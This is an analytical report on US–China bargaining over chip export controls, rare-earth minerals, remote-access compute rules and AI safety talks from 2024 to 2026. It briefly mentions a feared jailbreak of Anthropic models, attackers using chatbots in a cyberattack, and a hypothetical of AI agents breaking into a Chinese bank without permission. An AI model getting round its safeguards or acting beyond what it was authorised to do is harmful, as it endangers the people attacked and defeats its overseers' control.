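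In May the two governments suspended most of their new tariffs for 90 days but tightened export restrictions. According to CSIS, China stopped exporting rare earths entirely in mid-May, after the Commerce Department clarified how its rules applied to Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Washington then required licences to sell China chip-design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics. It also suspended existing licences for machine tools and aviation equipment. Ethane has no clear connection with national security. Washington probably chose it because losing it would hurt Chinese factories quickly, whereas a shortage of AI chips does its damage over years.

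In June, China agreed to issue licences for rare earths, and the United States agreed to withdraw its new controls and license sales of the H20. CSIS thinks Washington also promised, at least implicitly, not to add more export controls on China.

American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether they had traded the H20 for rare earth magnets. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told Congress in June that the administration had not traded chips for rare earths. In July Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the administration had included the H20 in its magnet deal, and Bessent then also called it a negotiating chip. The later accounts are easier to believe, because they match the terms CSIS gives and because admitting the trade invited criticism at home.

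The June deal mostly let each side buy again what it could buy in March. But Beijing had learned that it could get Washington to give up a control on AI chips by cutting off minerals.

In August Trump made a deal under which Nvidia and AMD would pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 in China. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) objected that if the chips endangered national security, the government should ban them, since a levy did nothing to make them safer. That is too strict, because a chip can be useful enough to China to be worth bargaining over without being so dangerous that the US should refuse any deal. Chatham House itself doubted that these chips would transform China's prospects in AI.

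Like CSIS, Chatham House worried about allies, since Washington had spent years persuading the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to give up sales to China. The levy also gave the US government income that it would lose if it restored the restriction.

### The affiliates rule and the Busan truce

On 29 September 2025, before the tariff suspension was due to end on 10 November, BIS issued the affiliates rule. Until then, placing a Chinese company on the Entity List had not automatically restricted the companies it owned. The new rule extended the restrictions to any company in which listed organisations together held at least 50 per cent. If one listed company owned 30 per cent of a factory in Malaysia and another owned 20 per cent, the unlisted factory faced the same restrictions as its owners. Where the owners faced different restrictions, the strictest applied, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China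 Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). An exporter who knew that a customer had a listed shareholder, but not the size of its stake, had to find out or apply for a licence.

The Entity List had grown sharply by then, so the affiliates rule reached many companies. CSIS counts 264 Chinese additions in 2024, compared with an average of ten a year from 2014 to 2018. BIS later estimated that suspending the rule would spare companies only 245 licence applications in a year. That figure probably understates the rule's effect, because many suppliers would have dropped a doubtful customer without applying.

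On 9 October China announced controls that copied several American methods. In its own version of the foreign direct product rule, Beijing claimed authority over goods that foreign companies made with Chinese rare earths. A magnet maker in a third country could therefore have needed Beijing's permission to export its magnets. The controls also included a 50 per cent ownership rule.

Trump and Xi agreed to suspend both sets of measures when they met at Busan on 30 October. Bessent announced the suspension of the affiliates rule in a television interview that day, as ArentFox Schiff (2025), an American law firm, pointed out with some surprise, since BIS had written the rule. The official notice followed in November. Each government set its own dates, and both extended them in the autumn of 2026:

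| Measure | Suspension first due to end | Suspension now ends |
|---|---|---|
| American affiliates rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese rare earth controls of 9 October 2025 | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese additional tariff of 24 per cent | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

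The ban in the last row dates from December 2024. Under the suspended clause, Chinese officials would refuse such exports to the United States "in principle" and examine graphite sales more strictly, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

Some of the other promises had no end date. The United States cut its fentanyl-related tariffs by ten percentage points. China agreed to end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain, as Fortune (2025) reported. China also promised to help restart exports from the Chinese factories of Nexperia, which makes older types of chip.

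The White House's list of American concessions did not include AI chips or chipmaking tools. The American chip controls of 2022 to 2024 and China's April 2025 licensing system for rare earths both stayed in force, although Beijing promised general licences to benefit American users.

### The H200, a concession with few takers

Less than six weeks after Busan, Trump eased a control on AI chips without announcing any Chinese concession in return. On 8 December 2025 he said American companies could sell Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. AMD and Intel would get similar terms. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) described the H200 as nearly six times as powerful as the H20 and far better than any chip then made in China. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained barred.

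The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington institute that favours strict controls, called the decision an even graver error than the one on the H20. The timing was awkward because federal agents had just arrested two businessmen while investigating a ring that allegedly smuggled H200s and similar chips to China. The US attorney on the case called such chips "the building blocks of AI superiority".

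But China was reluctant to buy the chips. FDD cited reports that Chinese authorities would limit sales and exclude the H200 from subsidy programmes. Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (July 2026) that Beijing had discouraged Chinese AI laboratories from buying the chip so that they would buy from Chinese manufacturers instead. That November, The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) still described the H200 shipments Washington had allowed as limited.

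Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as the clearest sign that China is not in an all-out race for the most capable AI, because a country in such a race would not refuse the better chip. But Beijing had other reasons to refuse. A chip industry needs customers to improve. Washington had also banned the H20 and allowed it again within a few months, so a Chinese laboratory that depended on the H200 would risk a sudden cut-off. And Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. The post is far from proof, but if DePue is right, turning down the H200 hurt those companies much less than Graylin and Rosenwasser suppose.

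China's limit on H200 purchases leaves Chinese laboratories with less compute than they could have, but it is not a self-limit that Beijing promised to Washington, and Beijing can drop it as soon as Chinese companies need the chips. American negotiators could no longer offer China access to the H200 in return for something else, and they had received no published concession for granting it.

### AI models as a controlled export

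In 2026 Washington extended its restrictions from chips to AI models. On 12 June BIS ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. BIS cited a possible "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model. By 1 July the Commerce Department had reversed its decision on Fable 5.

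This was a very blunt form of denial. It applied to British and Japanese users as much as Chinese ones. It also applied to many of the engineers who build such models, since by Graylin and Rosenwasser's figures up to 70 per cent of the technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad. There is no sign that Washington intended to trade it with Beijing or got anything in return for reversing it.

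A company can withdraw access to a model in an evening, which would make access easy to trade in one respect, but a customer who loses it can often switch to a rival model. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone may download and run on their own hardware, and advertised it as free of borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was no coincidence. Z.ai must have trained the model before the order, so the order can explain at most the release date and the advertising. The order still gave foreign companies a good reason to keep an alternative ready.

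### Renting chips abroad

Remote access had become a much larger gap in the controls. In October 2023 BIS barred companies from exporting advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. As a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and new data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

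Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The estimate is uncertain because customers have good reason to hide what they rent. If it is roughly right, Chinese companies were getting far more compute from foreign data centres than from the H200s Trump had offered them.

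According to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*, Bessent spent months pressing for a rule to close the gap, while Lutnick favoured a less restrictive approach and other advisers worried about upsetting Xi. The balance shifted in November 2026, when Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls, resigned after reports linked him to a former executive of Megaspeed. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. American officials suspected it of diverting some to China, which it denies.

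The Commerce Department released the new rule on 16 November. Its press release, from BIS, described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely disown a rule so plainly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes four main changes:

1. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides Chinese companies, or companies from other countries under an American arms embargo, with more than a set amount of compute.
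2. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence, unless the recipient belongs to an American company that reports on its use of them.
3. Chip factories and packaging companies face tighter rules when they export advanced chips for designers in countries that need a licence.
4. The rule formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, a measure of January 2025 that would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide.

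Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates also needs licences, except for transactions between companies that Washington has approved in advance. It notes that by cancelling the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS removed a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. BIS had never enforced that control. In the same document, Washington therefore restricted chip rentals and gave up a legal basis for restricting models.

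The threshold in the first change is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and so scores about 15,800. The threshold is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips,

close to the figure of about 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. That is very few by the standards of the industry. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, Megaspeed's purchases would come to 120,000 chips, about 160 times the threshold.

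BIS counts the compute at a single data centre or across linked ones. A Chinese company could in principle rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected buildings and stay below the limit at every site. Those chips might be enough to answer users' questions, which separate machines can do independently. They would be much less useful for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. The rule therefore restricts training more than everyday use, which fits its stated purpose of making it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers see in an online store.

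Suppliers must check who their customers' customers are. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers intermediaries that train or provide models for Chinese companies. If a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, officials will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a worse status under American export rules. Days before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

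The legal basis is less secure than the wording suggests. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over this kind of service, which implies that it once doubted it had that authority. BIS now says that selling such compute to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, but that position is harder to accept because its own guidance had suggested otherwise.

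### Beijing's response

The rule came out three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, and took effect on the day of the meeting. China's Ministry of Commerce said on 17 November that the rule ran counter to understandings between the two leaders. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

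The public record supports only part of China's complaint. The White House's account of Busan contains no American promise to leave chip controls as they were. But CSIS had reported an implicit promise of that kind in June 2025, and it also found that after Busan Washington had in effect paused all export control actions that might affect China. Beijing could reasonably have believed that the bargain included a year of restraint, though Washington could reply that it had never signed such a commitment.

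On 24 November, five days after the new rule took effect, China extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony instead of retaliating at once by cutting off minerals. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) notes that the extension came hours after Trump had helped Huang return as Nvidia's chief executive. Beijing may have expected Huang to resume his campaign against the controls, but the wider truce still had six weeks to run, which was reason enough on its own to extend the suspension.

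The next day, the Trump administration opened another dispute by announcing plans for new tariffs, including 20 per cent on Chinese goods. It planned to impose them under a different law from the emergency tariffs that the Supreme Court had overturned earlier in 2026. China's commerce ministry reserved the right to respond. The two governments were still negotiating a further extension of the truce, and VOA (2026) expected Xi to meet Trump again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

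### What each side gave

In both exchanges of 2025, the two governments mainly withdrew recent threats. Washington suspended the affiliates rule six weeks after it took effect, and Beijing had announced its October controls only three weeks before Busan. Neither government accepted limits on the capabilities or use of its own AI, and both kept the right to restore what they had suspended.

At Busan, China gave up somewhat more than the October controls. It also agreed to ease its restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony, which it had banned in retaliation for the American chip controls of December 2024, even though those chip controls remained. In return China got lower tariffs, which matter to its exporters but do not directly help its AI laboratories. The June exchange came closer to a trade in AI inputs, because it included the H20.

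American officials told the Los Angeles Times in November 2026 that export controls were not up for negotiation in talks with China. That is hard to reconcile with the H20 and the affiliates rule. The officials may have meant only the controls on the most advanced chips and tools, which Washington has kept out of its deals so far. Beijing still has good reason to keep asking for relief. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls the American restrictions the "key obstacle to China's AI progress".

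### How mutual vulnerability holds the truce

The truce has lasted mainly because each country can seriously harm the other at short notice by withholding supplies that can't be replaced quickly. China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony in 2025, according to US Geological Survey estimates reported in The Straits Times. The United States controls chips and design software, and showed in May 2025 that it would also restrict exports of ethane and aviation equipment.

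This kind of deterrence weakens as substitutes appear. Suppose a mineral cut-off would cost American industry $10 billion a month until new mines and refineries were built, which would take 24 months. The total loss would be $240 billion, so Washington would hold back from a new chip control it valued at $150 billion. After a year of construction, the remaining 12 months of exposure would amount to $120 billion, and the control would begin to look worthwhile. The same reasoning applies to Beijing as it builds up its own chip industry.

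The Busan truce has no equivalent of the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defences, which deliberately kept Washington and Moscow vulnerable to each other. On the trip during which he agreed the truce, Trump signed critical minerals agreements with Japan, Malaysia and Thailand, and in November 2026 he was promoting similar deals with India, Australia and Japan. Beijing was steering its laboratories towards Chinese chips and, as CSIS found, financing Chinese design software. Both governments are using the truce to prepare for its end, which is sensible for each of them, but every new refinery and chip factory makes the truce less stable.

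But substitutes take years, and neither country was close to independence at the end of 2026. That may explain why China threatened countermeasures over remote access but kept exporting minerals. The Straits Times credits China's mineral controls with helping to force Washington to back down in 2025. Cutting off minerals over every new rule would push American buyers to find other suppliers sooner, which would weaken the threat.

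### Short renewals and new restrictions

The truce has never been secure. The tariff part began in May 2025 with a 90-day term. Trump signed the first extension, also for 90 days, hours before that term ran out, according to The Nation Thailand's *US, China prolong tariff truce for 90 days* (2025). At Busan the two sides agreed to a full year, but in September 2026 they added only two months.

Companies often learned at the last moment which rules would apply. Bessent announced the latest extension on 24 September, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) did not appear on the public register until 5 November, four days before the suspension would have ended. China renewed its suspension of the minerals ban three days before it was due to expire. Global Times' *China, US extend Kuala Lumpur trade arrangement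 to Jan 10* (2026) reported that China's Ministry of Commerce said the latest extension would give businesses a relatively stable and predictable environment. The extension lasts only two months, which gives little predictability to a company deciding where to build a magnet factory.

One argument for short terms is that each renewal lets both governments check whether the other has kept its word, so neither has to trust the other for long. In early November 2026 Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, pressed China for "concrete actions" on its promises about farm purchases, rare earths and other minerals, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate* (2026). A complaint like that carries more weight when an expiry date is approaching.

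But frequent deadlines also encourage each side to introduce new restrictions that it can trade away. The affiliates rule and China's October controls both appeared in the six weeks before the 2025 tariff truce was due to end, and both governments soon gave them up. Washington is less likely to have timed the remote-access rule for this purpose. According to the Los Angeles Times, disagreement within the administration had delayed that rule for months, and it came out just after the Nvidia scandal. Beijing may still find it hard to tell a genuine security measure from a bargaining chip when the measure is announced days before a summit.

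CSIS suggests that the two governments negotiate over export controls in general, including how they add companies to their lists and remove them, how they check who uses the goods, and how far their rules reach into other countries. Such an agreement could settle whether a rule like the one on remote access breaks the truce, but it would not limit anyone's AI. CSIS expects the talks to be difficult. Washington would have to accept limits on the foreign direct product rule, and Beijing would want to keep the similar powers it has just created.

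The American suspension of the affiliates rule ends on 10 January 2027 and the Chinese suspension of the minerals ban on 27 January, so Beijing will know what Washington has done before it has to decide about gallium. Both suspensions end before the remote-access rule has its full effect on existing customers, because data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February, to obtain licences. If Washington is willing to negotiate over export controls after all, it could still offer to narrow that rule in exchange for minerals, as it did with design software in June 2025.

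## The US–China talks on AI safety, 2024–2026

While they traded restrictions on chips and minerals, the United States and China also talked about the dangers of AI. Each government could have offered limits on its own AI in these talks. By late November 2026 they had produced a statement on nuclear weapons, a regular dialogue and a plan for a channel to report incidents. Bessent also claimed an agreement on military AI, which China described much more vaguely in its account of the same meeting. None of this limits how capable a model either country may build.

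### Geneva and the nuclear statement, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion "veered into political and trade concerns".

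MacCarthy and Schonander blame the mismatch between the delegations, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Beijing said publicly after the meeting that its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI, so China had sent diplomats because its complaint was diplomatic. The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 affected Chinese laboratories far more than anything else Washington had done about AI, and it would have been strange for China not to raise them.

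In November 2024, at a summit in Peru, Biden and Xi each said that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a use limit, since it doesn't cap either country's warheads or AI. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that the statements were not a formal agreement and that neither side made its restraint conditional on the other's. In their view, the two governments negotiated only when and where to announce a policy each already favoured.

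If so, neither side gave anything up by making the promise, but it could still be useful. A government that suspects its rival of automating nuclear launches to react faster may feel pressure to do the same. A public statement by both leaders makes that a little less likely, although neither country can inspect the other's command system. The wording also allows AI in the systems that detect an attack and advise commanders, so a person could make the final decision, as promised, based on a machine's false alarm.

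### Beijing and Washington, 2026

The talks resumed after a change of American president and the announcement of a new AI model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model publicly. The company gave access to selected organisations, none of them Chinese, so that they could repair their systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point in reviving the talks.

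Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. Both governments confirmed that they would talk, but only Bessent's account includes the protocol. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit did not mention AI, although it was detailed enough to name yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium among the minerals that American buyers were short of.

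The September summit in Washington produced more. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American announcement, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), matches the Chinese one in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) almost word for word on these points. Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who leads the trade talks, had held preparatory talks in New York on 20 September. There they discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制*.

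The two accounts differ on what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", a change Trump had been promoting. According to Lianhe Zaobao, China's foreign ministry replied that it respected the American wording and that the parties could seek consensus as AI developed. Chinese officials kept calling it AI. The dispute is trivial in itself, but Washington had announced the change as a joint decision, while Beijing treated it as an American preference.

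The two governments had also agreed on a channel before working out what it was for. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that the White House gave no starting date and did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that, a week after the summit, Bessent said the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China. He seems to have been describing the same channel, which suggests that Washington had not yet proposed a design.

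China had previously favoured broad international rules for AI, while the United States preferred a narrow focus on safety and warnings. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether China had accepted the American approach. Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main forum for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking with the United States, according to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency.

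The September summit also dealt with military crises, as distinct from AI incidents. The two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, but said analysts valued the new working groups because they could help keep disputes from escalating.

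### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November Bessent described his plans for the dialogue to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". They would also set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether that channel was working yet. An exchange of testing methods would not oblige either country to test anything. Xie Feng, China's ambassador, spoke at the same event and supported cooperation only in general terms.

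Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the major achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The Chinese account differs from Bessent's. Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relied on Xinhua. This statement expresses Xi's own view and mentions neither an agreement nor armed forces. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) printed the two versions side by side, but its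 headline followed Bessent's. The Chinese summary also promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, and the White House had not yet published its own summary.

Bessent may well be right that the leaders agreed on the point in conversation, since it goes only slightly beyond what Biden and Xi said about nuclear weapons and fits Xi's own language. But after September's disagreement over the name of the technology, Bessent's word alone does not establish that Beijing considers itself bound.

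It is also unclear what the agreement would forbid, because Bessent described it in three ways in one interview:

- Humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- No major military operation should start without a human being involved.

Suppose a commander orders an attack by 500 drones, which then choose their own targets. The attack satisfies the last version, because a person launched it, but violates the first, because the drones make hundreds of military decisions without human involvement. The middle version could be read either way. Both countries could build and use such drones under the weakest reading, so the choice of phrase determines whether the promise restricts much.

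All three would be very hard to verify. Satellites could count missile silos in 1972, but they cannot show whether a drone waits for a person's approval before it fires. An inspector would need to examine the software, and neither military is likely to show its targeting software to the other. Even if one did, it could change the software after the inspector left.

### Limits and information

| Commitment | American account | Chinese account | Kind |
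|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | affirmed | affirmed | use limit |
| Protocol against non-state actors getting AI models, May 2026 | announced by Bessent | confirmed only a dialogue | exchange of information |
| AI dialogue, May and September 2026 | confirmed | confirmed | exchange of information |
| Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | confirmed | confirmed | exchange of information |
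| Exchange of methods for testing models, November 2026 | expected by Bessent | no specific promise | exchange of information |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | claimed by Bessent | general call for human control of AI | use limit, if confirmed |

The protocol's classification is provisional because Bessent spoke of best practices. If the two governments required their companies to withhold certain models from the public, they would accept a real limit. It would restrict China more, because Chinese developers release almost all their models for anyone to download.

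The table lists no capability limits. Neither government has promised to cap its compute, the size of its training runs or the abilities of its models, and none of the listed commitments would slow either side. Testing before release might delay a product by some weeks if both countries made it compulsory, but the developer could keep using the model internally and start training the next one. Sharing safety methods might even speed up the side that learns more, because techniques that make a model more reliable also make it more useful to customers.

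The incident channel could still improve crisis stability, though it would not affect the gap between the two countries or their reasons to race. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese bank without anyone's permission, Beijing would need to know quickly whether it was facing an accident or an attack. A prompt and credible American warning might prevent retaliation.

But a warning helps only if the other side believes it. A government that had deliberately launched a cyberattack could also use the channel to call it an accident, so Beijing would want evidence, such as records of what the agents had done. Those records might reveal how the American model works or where its defences are weak. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem, on a larger scale, with weapons inspections. This makes the question of what information to share, which is still undecided, the hardest part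 of the design.

### Whether relief paid for any of this

The United States did not ease restrictions on China in exchange for the nuclear statement. About two weeks after Biden and Xi made it, the United States issued the chip controls of December 2024, and China retaliated with its minerals ban.

The September 2026 agreements are harder to separate from trade. China's official list of eight outcomes, reproduced by China Youth Online, includes the AI dialogue and incident channel as one item. Another item covers tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and the extension of the trade truce. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's Commerce Ministry described the AI dialogue as part of the existing trade consultations, with He and Bessent in charge of both, and said the two had already held a first session.

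Still, neither government made the AI items a condition of the trade items. The tariff cuts and the truce extension were reciprocal, with each side making a trade concession in return for the other's. Beijing may have accepted the incident channel partly to keep the trade talks friendly, but China gave up almost nothing by accepting it and so hardly needed a concession in return.

Washington tightened its restrictions instead of easing them, issuing the rule on remote access three days before the Shenzhen meeting. According to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a report from the news aggregator HeadTopics, neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese summary of the meeting mentioned the chip controls, which American officials had called non-negotiable. According to the same report, Trump told Fox News that week that the United States might let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two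 or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He publicly offered this future relief without asking for any limit on Chinese AI in return.

### What the two governments say about slowing down

Neither government has proposed slowing AI development. Before the Washington summit, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was also China's position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi was more cautious at the White House, saying that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to develop AI for good and keep it under human control. His statement is compatible with Trump's claim about China's position but does not confirm it.

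Trump's main objection to limits is that China would gain from them. In a CBS interview released on 8 November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", but he did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind a country that had none, according to The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS*. China does have rules. Since 2023 it has required many providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment, but the requirements are largely about content and do not cap a model's capabilities. Trump would have a stronger argument if he said that China does not limit how fast it develops AI.

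Bessent's speech two days later contained no commitment on pace either. After Shenzhen he told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. By that reasoning, American restraint would be a risk. He said the competition would not affect the military agreement, which is plausible only because the agreement would not restrict the competition.

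China says it wants specialised AI that raises productivity across its industries, not an all-powerful superintelligence, and it portrays the loosely regulated American companies as the threat to the world, according to the Los Angeles Times. If this were wholly true, China would lose little by promising not to build the most powerful general models, and it could ask the United States to do the same. It has made no such offer in these talks. One reason may be that Chinese companies adapt these general models for factories and offices. Another may be that China is behind the United States and does not want to commit to staying behind.

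### Whether chip controls belong in the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander want to leave export controls out of the dialogue, which they think should not be a negotiation. Technical experts from both governments would meet often to compare how they test models for a short list of dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. Each country would adopt a safety measure because it found it useful, without waiting for a concession.

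Their case rests partly on the Geneva talks, where broader disputes left little room for technical ones. They also argue that separation would let American supporters of strict chip controls back the talks. They rule out trading US sales of more powerful chips to China for Chinese restrictions on its downloadable models. The separation protects China's interests as well as America's, since they also don't want Washington to use safety talks to limit Chinese capabilities, which Beijing would see as another form of export control.

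Parallel action works for measures that benefit a country whatever its rival does, but not for a slowdown. Suppose each country gains 4 if both slow down and nothing if neither does. If only one slows down, it loses 10 and its rival gains 8. Each country then does better by carrying on, whatever the other chooses. If its rival slows down, it gains 8 instead of 4, and if its rival carries on, it avoids losing 10. Both would prefer a joint slowdown to an open race, but they would not reach one by deciding separately. Each would have to promise to slow down on condition that the other does, and they would need some way to check that both comply.

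Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the dialogue to attempt something like this. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as hoping for safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. He also wants stricter export controls and agrees that the dialogue should not cover them. These goals are compatible, since the United States and the Soviet Union traded limits in SALT I while the Western embargo continued. But he would be asking China to accept the larger constraint while the United States tightened its restrictions, and it is hard to see why Beijing would agree.

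The best argument for linking chip controls to the safety talks is that China wants access to chips more than it wants advice on testing models, so talks that exclude chips give it little reason to accept a burdensome limit. Remler expects Chinese officials to bring up the export controls whatever Washington says. But the link could also work against safety. If Washington traded chips for safety measures, Beijing would have a reason to hold back measures it would otherwise have adopted anyway, and a later quarrel over chips could shut down the incident channel when both sides most needed it. When the Soviet–American trade agreement collapsed in 1975, the arms talks continued, largely because the two had stayed separate.

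McGuire has argued that even tighter controls would not rule out cooperation on safety. The Shenzhen meeting partly supports this, since Xi received Trump warmly and called for closer coordination on AI on the day the remote-access rule took effect. But China had made no promise there that required a significant sacrifice, so its willingness to keep talking does not show that it would accept real limits under the same conditions.

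AI safety and chip restrictions are already more closely linked in practice than American officials suggest. MacCarthy and Schonander had worried that China might send Cai Qi, a senior Communist Party figure, without enough technical expertise behind him. Instead, both countries put their chief trade negotiators, Bessent and He, in charge. The two men also handle the tariff truce and mineral supplies, and Bessent pushed for the new restriction on remote access. Beijing could let a dispute over chips slow the work on AI safety without formally linking the two, because the same negotiators would have to settle both.

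## Proposed AI bargains and what each side would give

Writers outside government have proposed bargains that go much further than anything the United States and China have agreed to. Some would loosen chip controls in exchange for Chinese help in keeping dangerous AI away from criminals and terrorists. Others would tighten the controls until China asked for limits on AI, or would have both countries slow AI development. A few critics oppose any binding agreement. The sharpest dispute is over whether the United States should begin by pressuring China or by easing restrictions.

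### Relief in exchange for closed models

Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, supported the chip controls in January 2023. He began to doubt them when DeepSeek released a strong model in 2025. In 2026, after visiting China, he argued in the New York Times that they had failed. He would still not drop them unilaterally, and told The Wire China that the United States could negotiate with the controls in place, then loosen or remove them as a "sweetener" if the deal required it.

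Mallaby wants a deal on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't cut off a user who uses the model to commit crimes. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a podcast debate with McGuire, he contrasts this with a cyberattack in Mexico in which the attackers used Claude and ChatGPT, and Anthropic and OpenAI were able to shut off their access.

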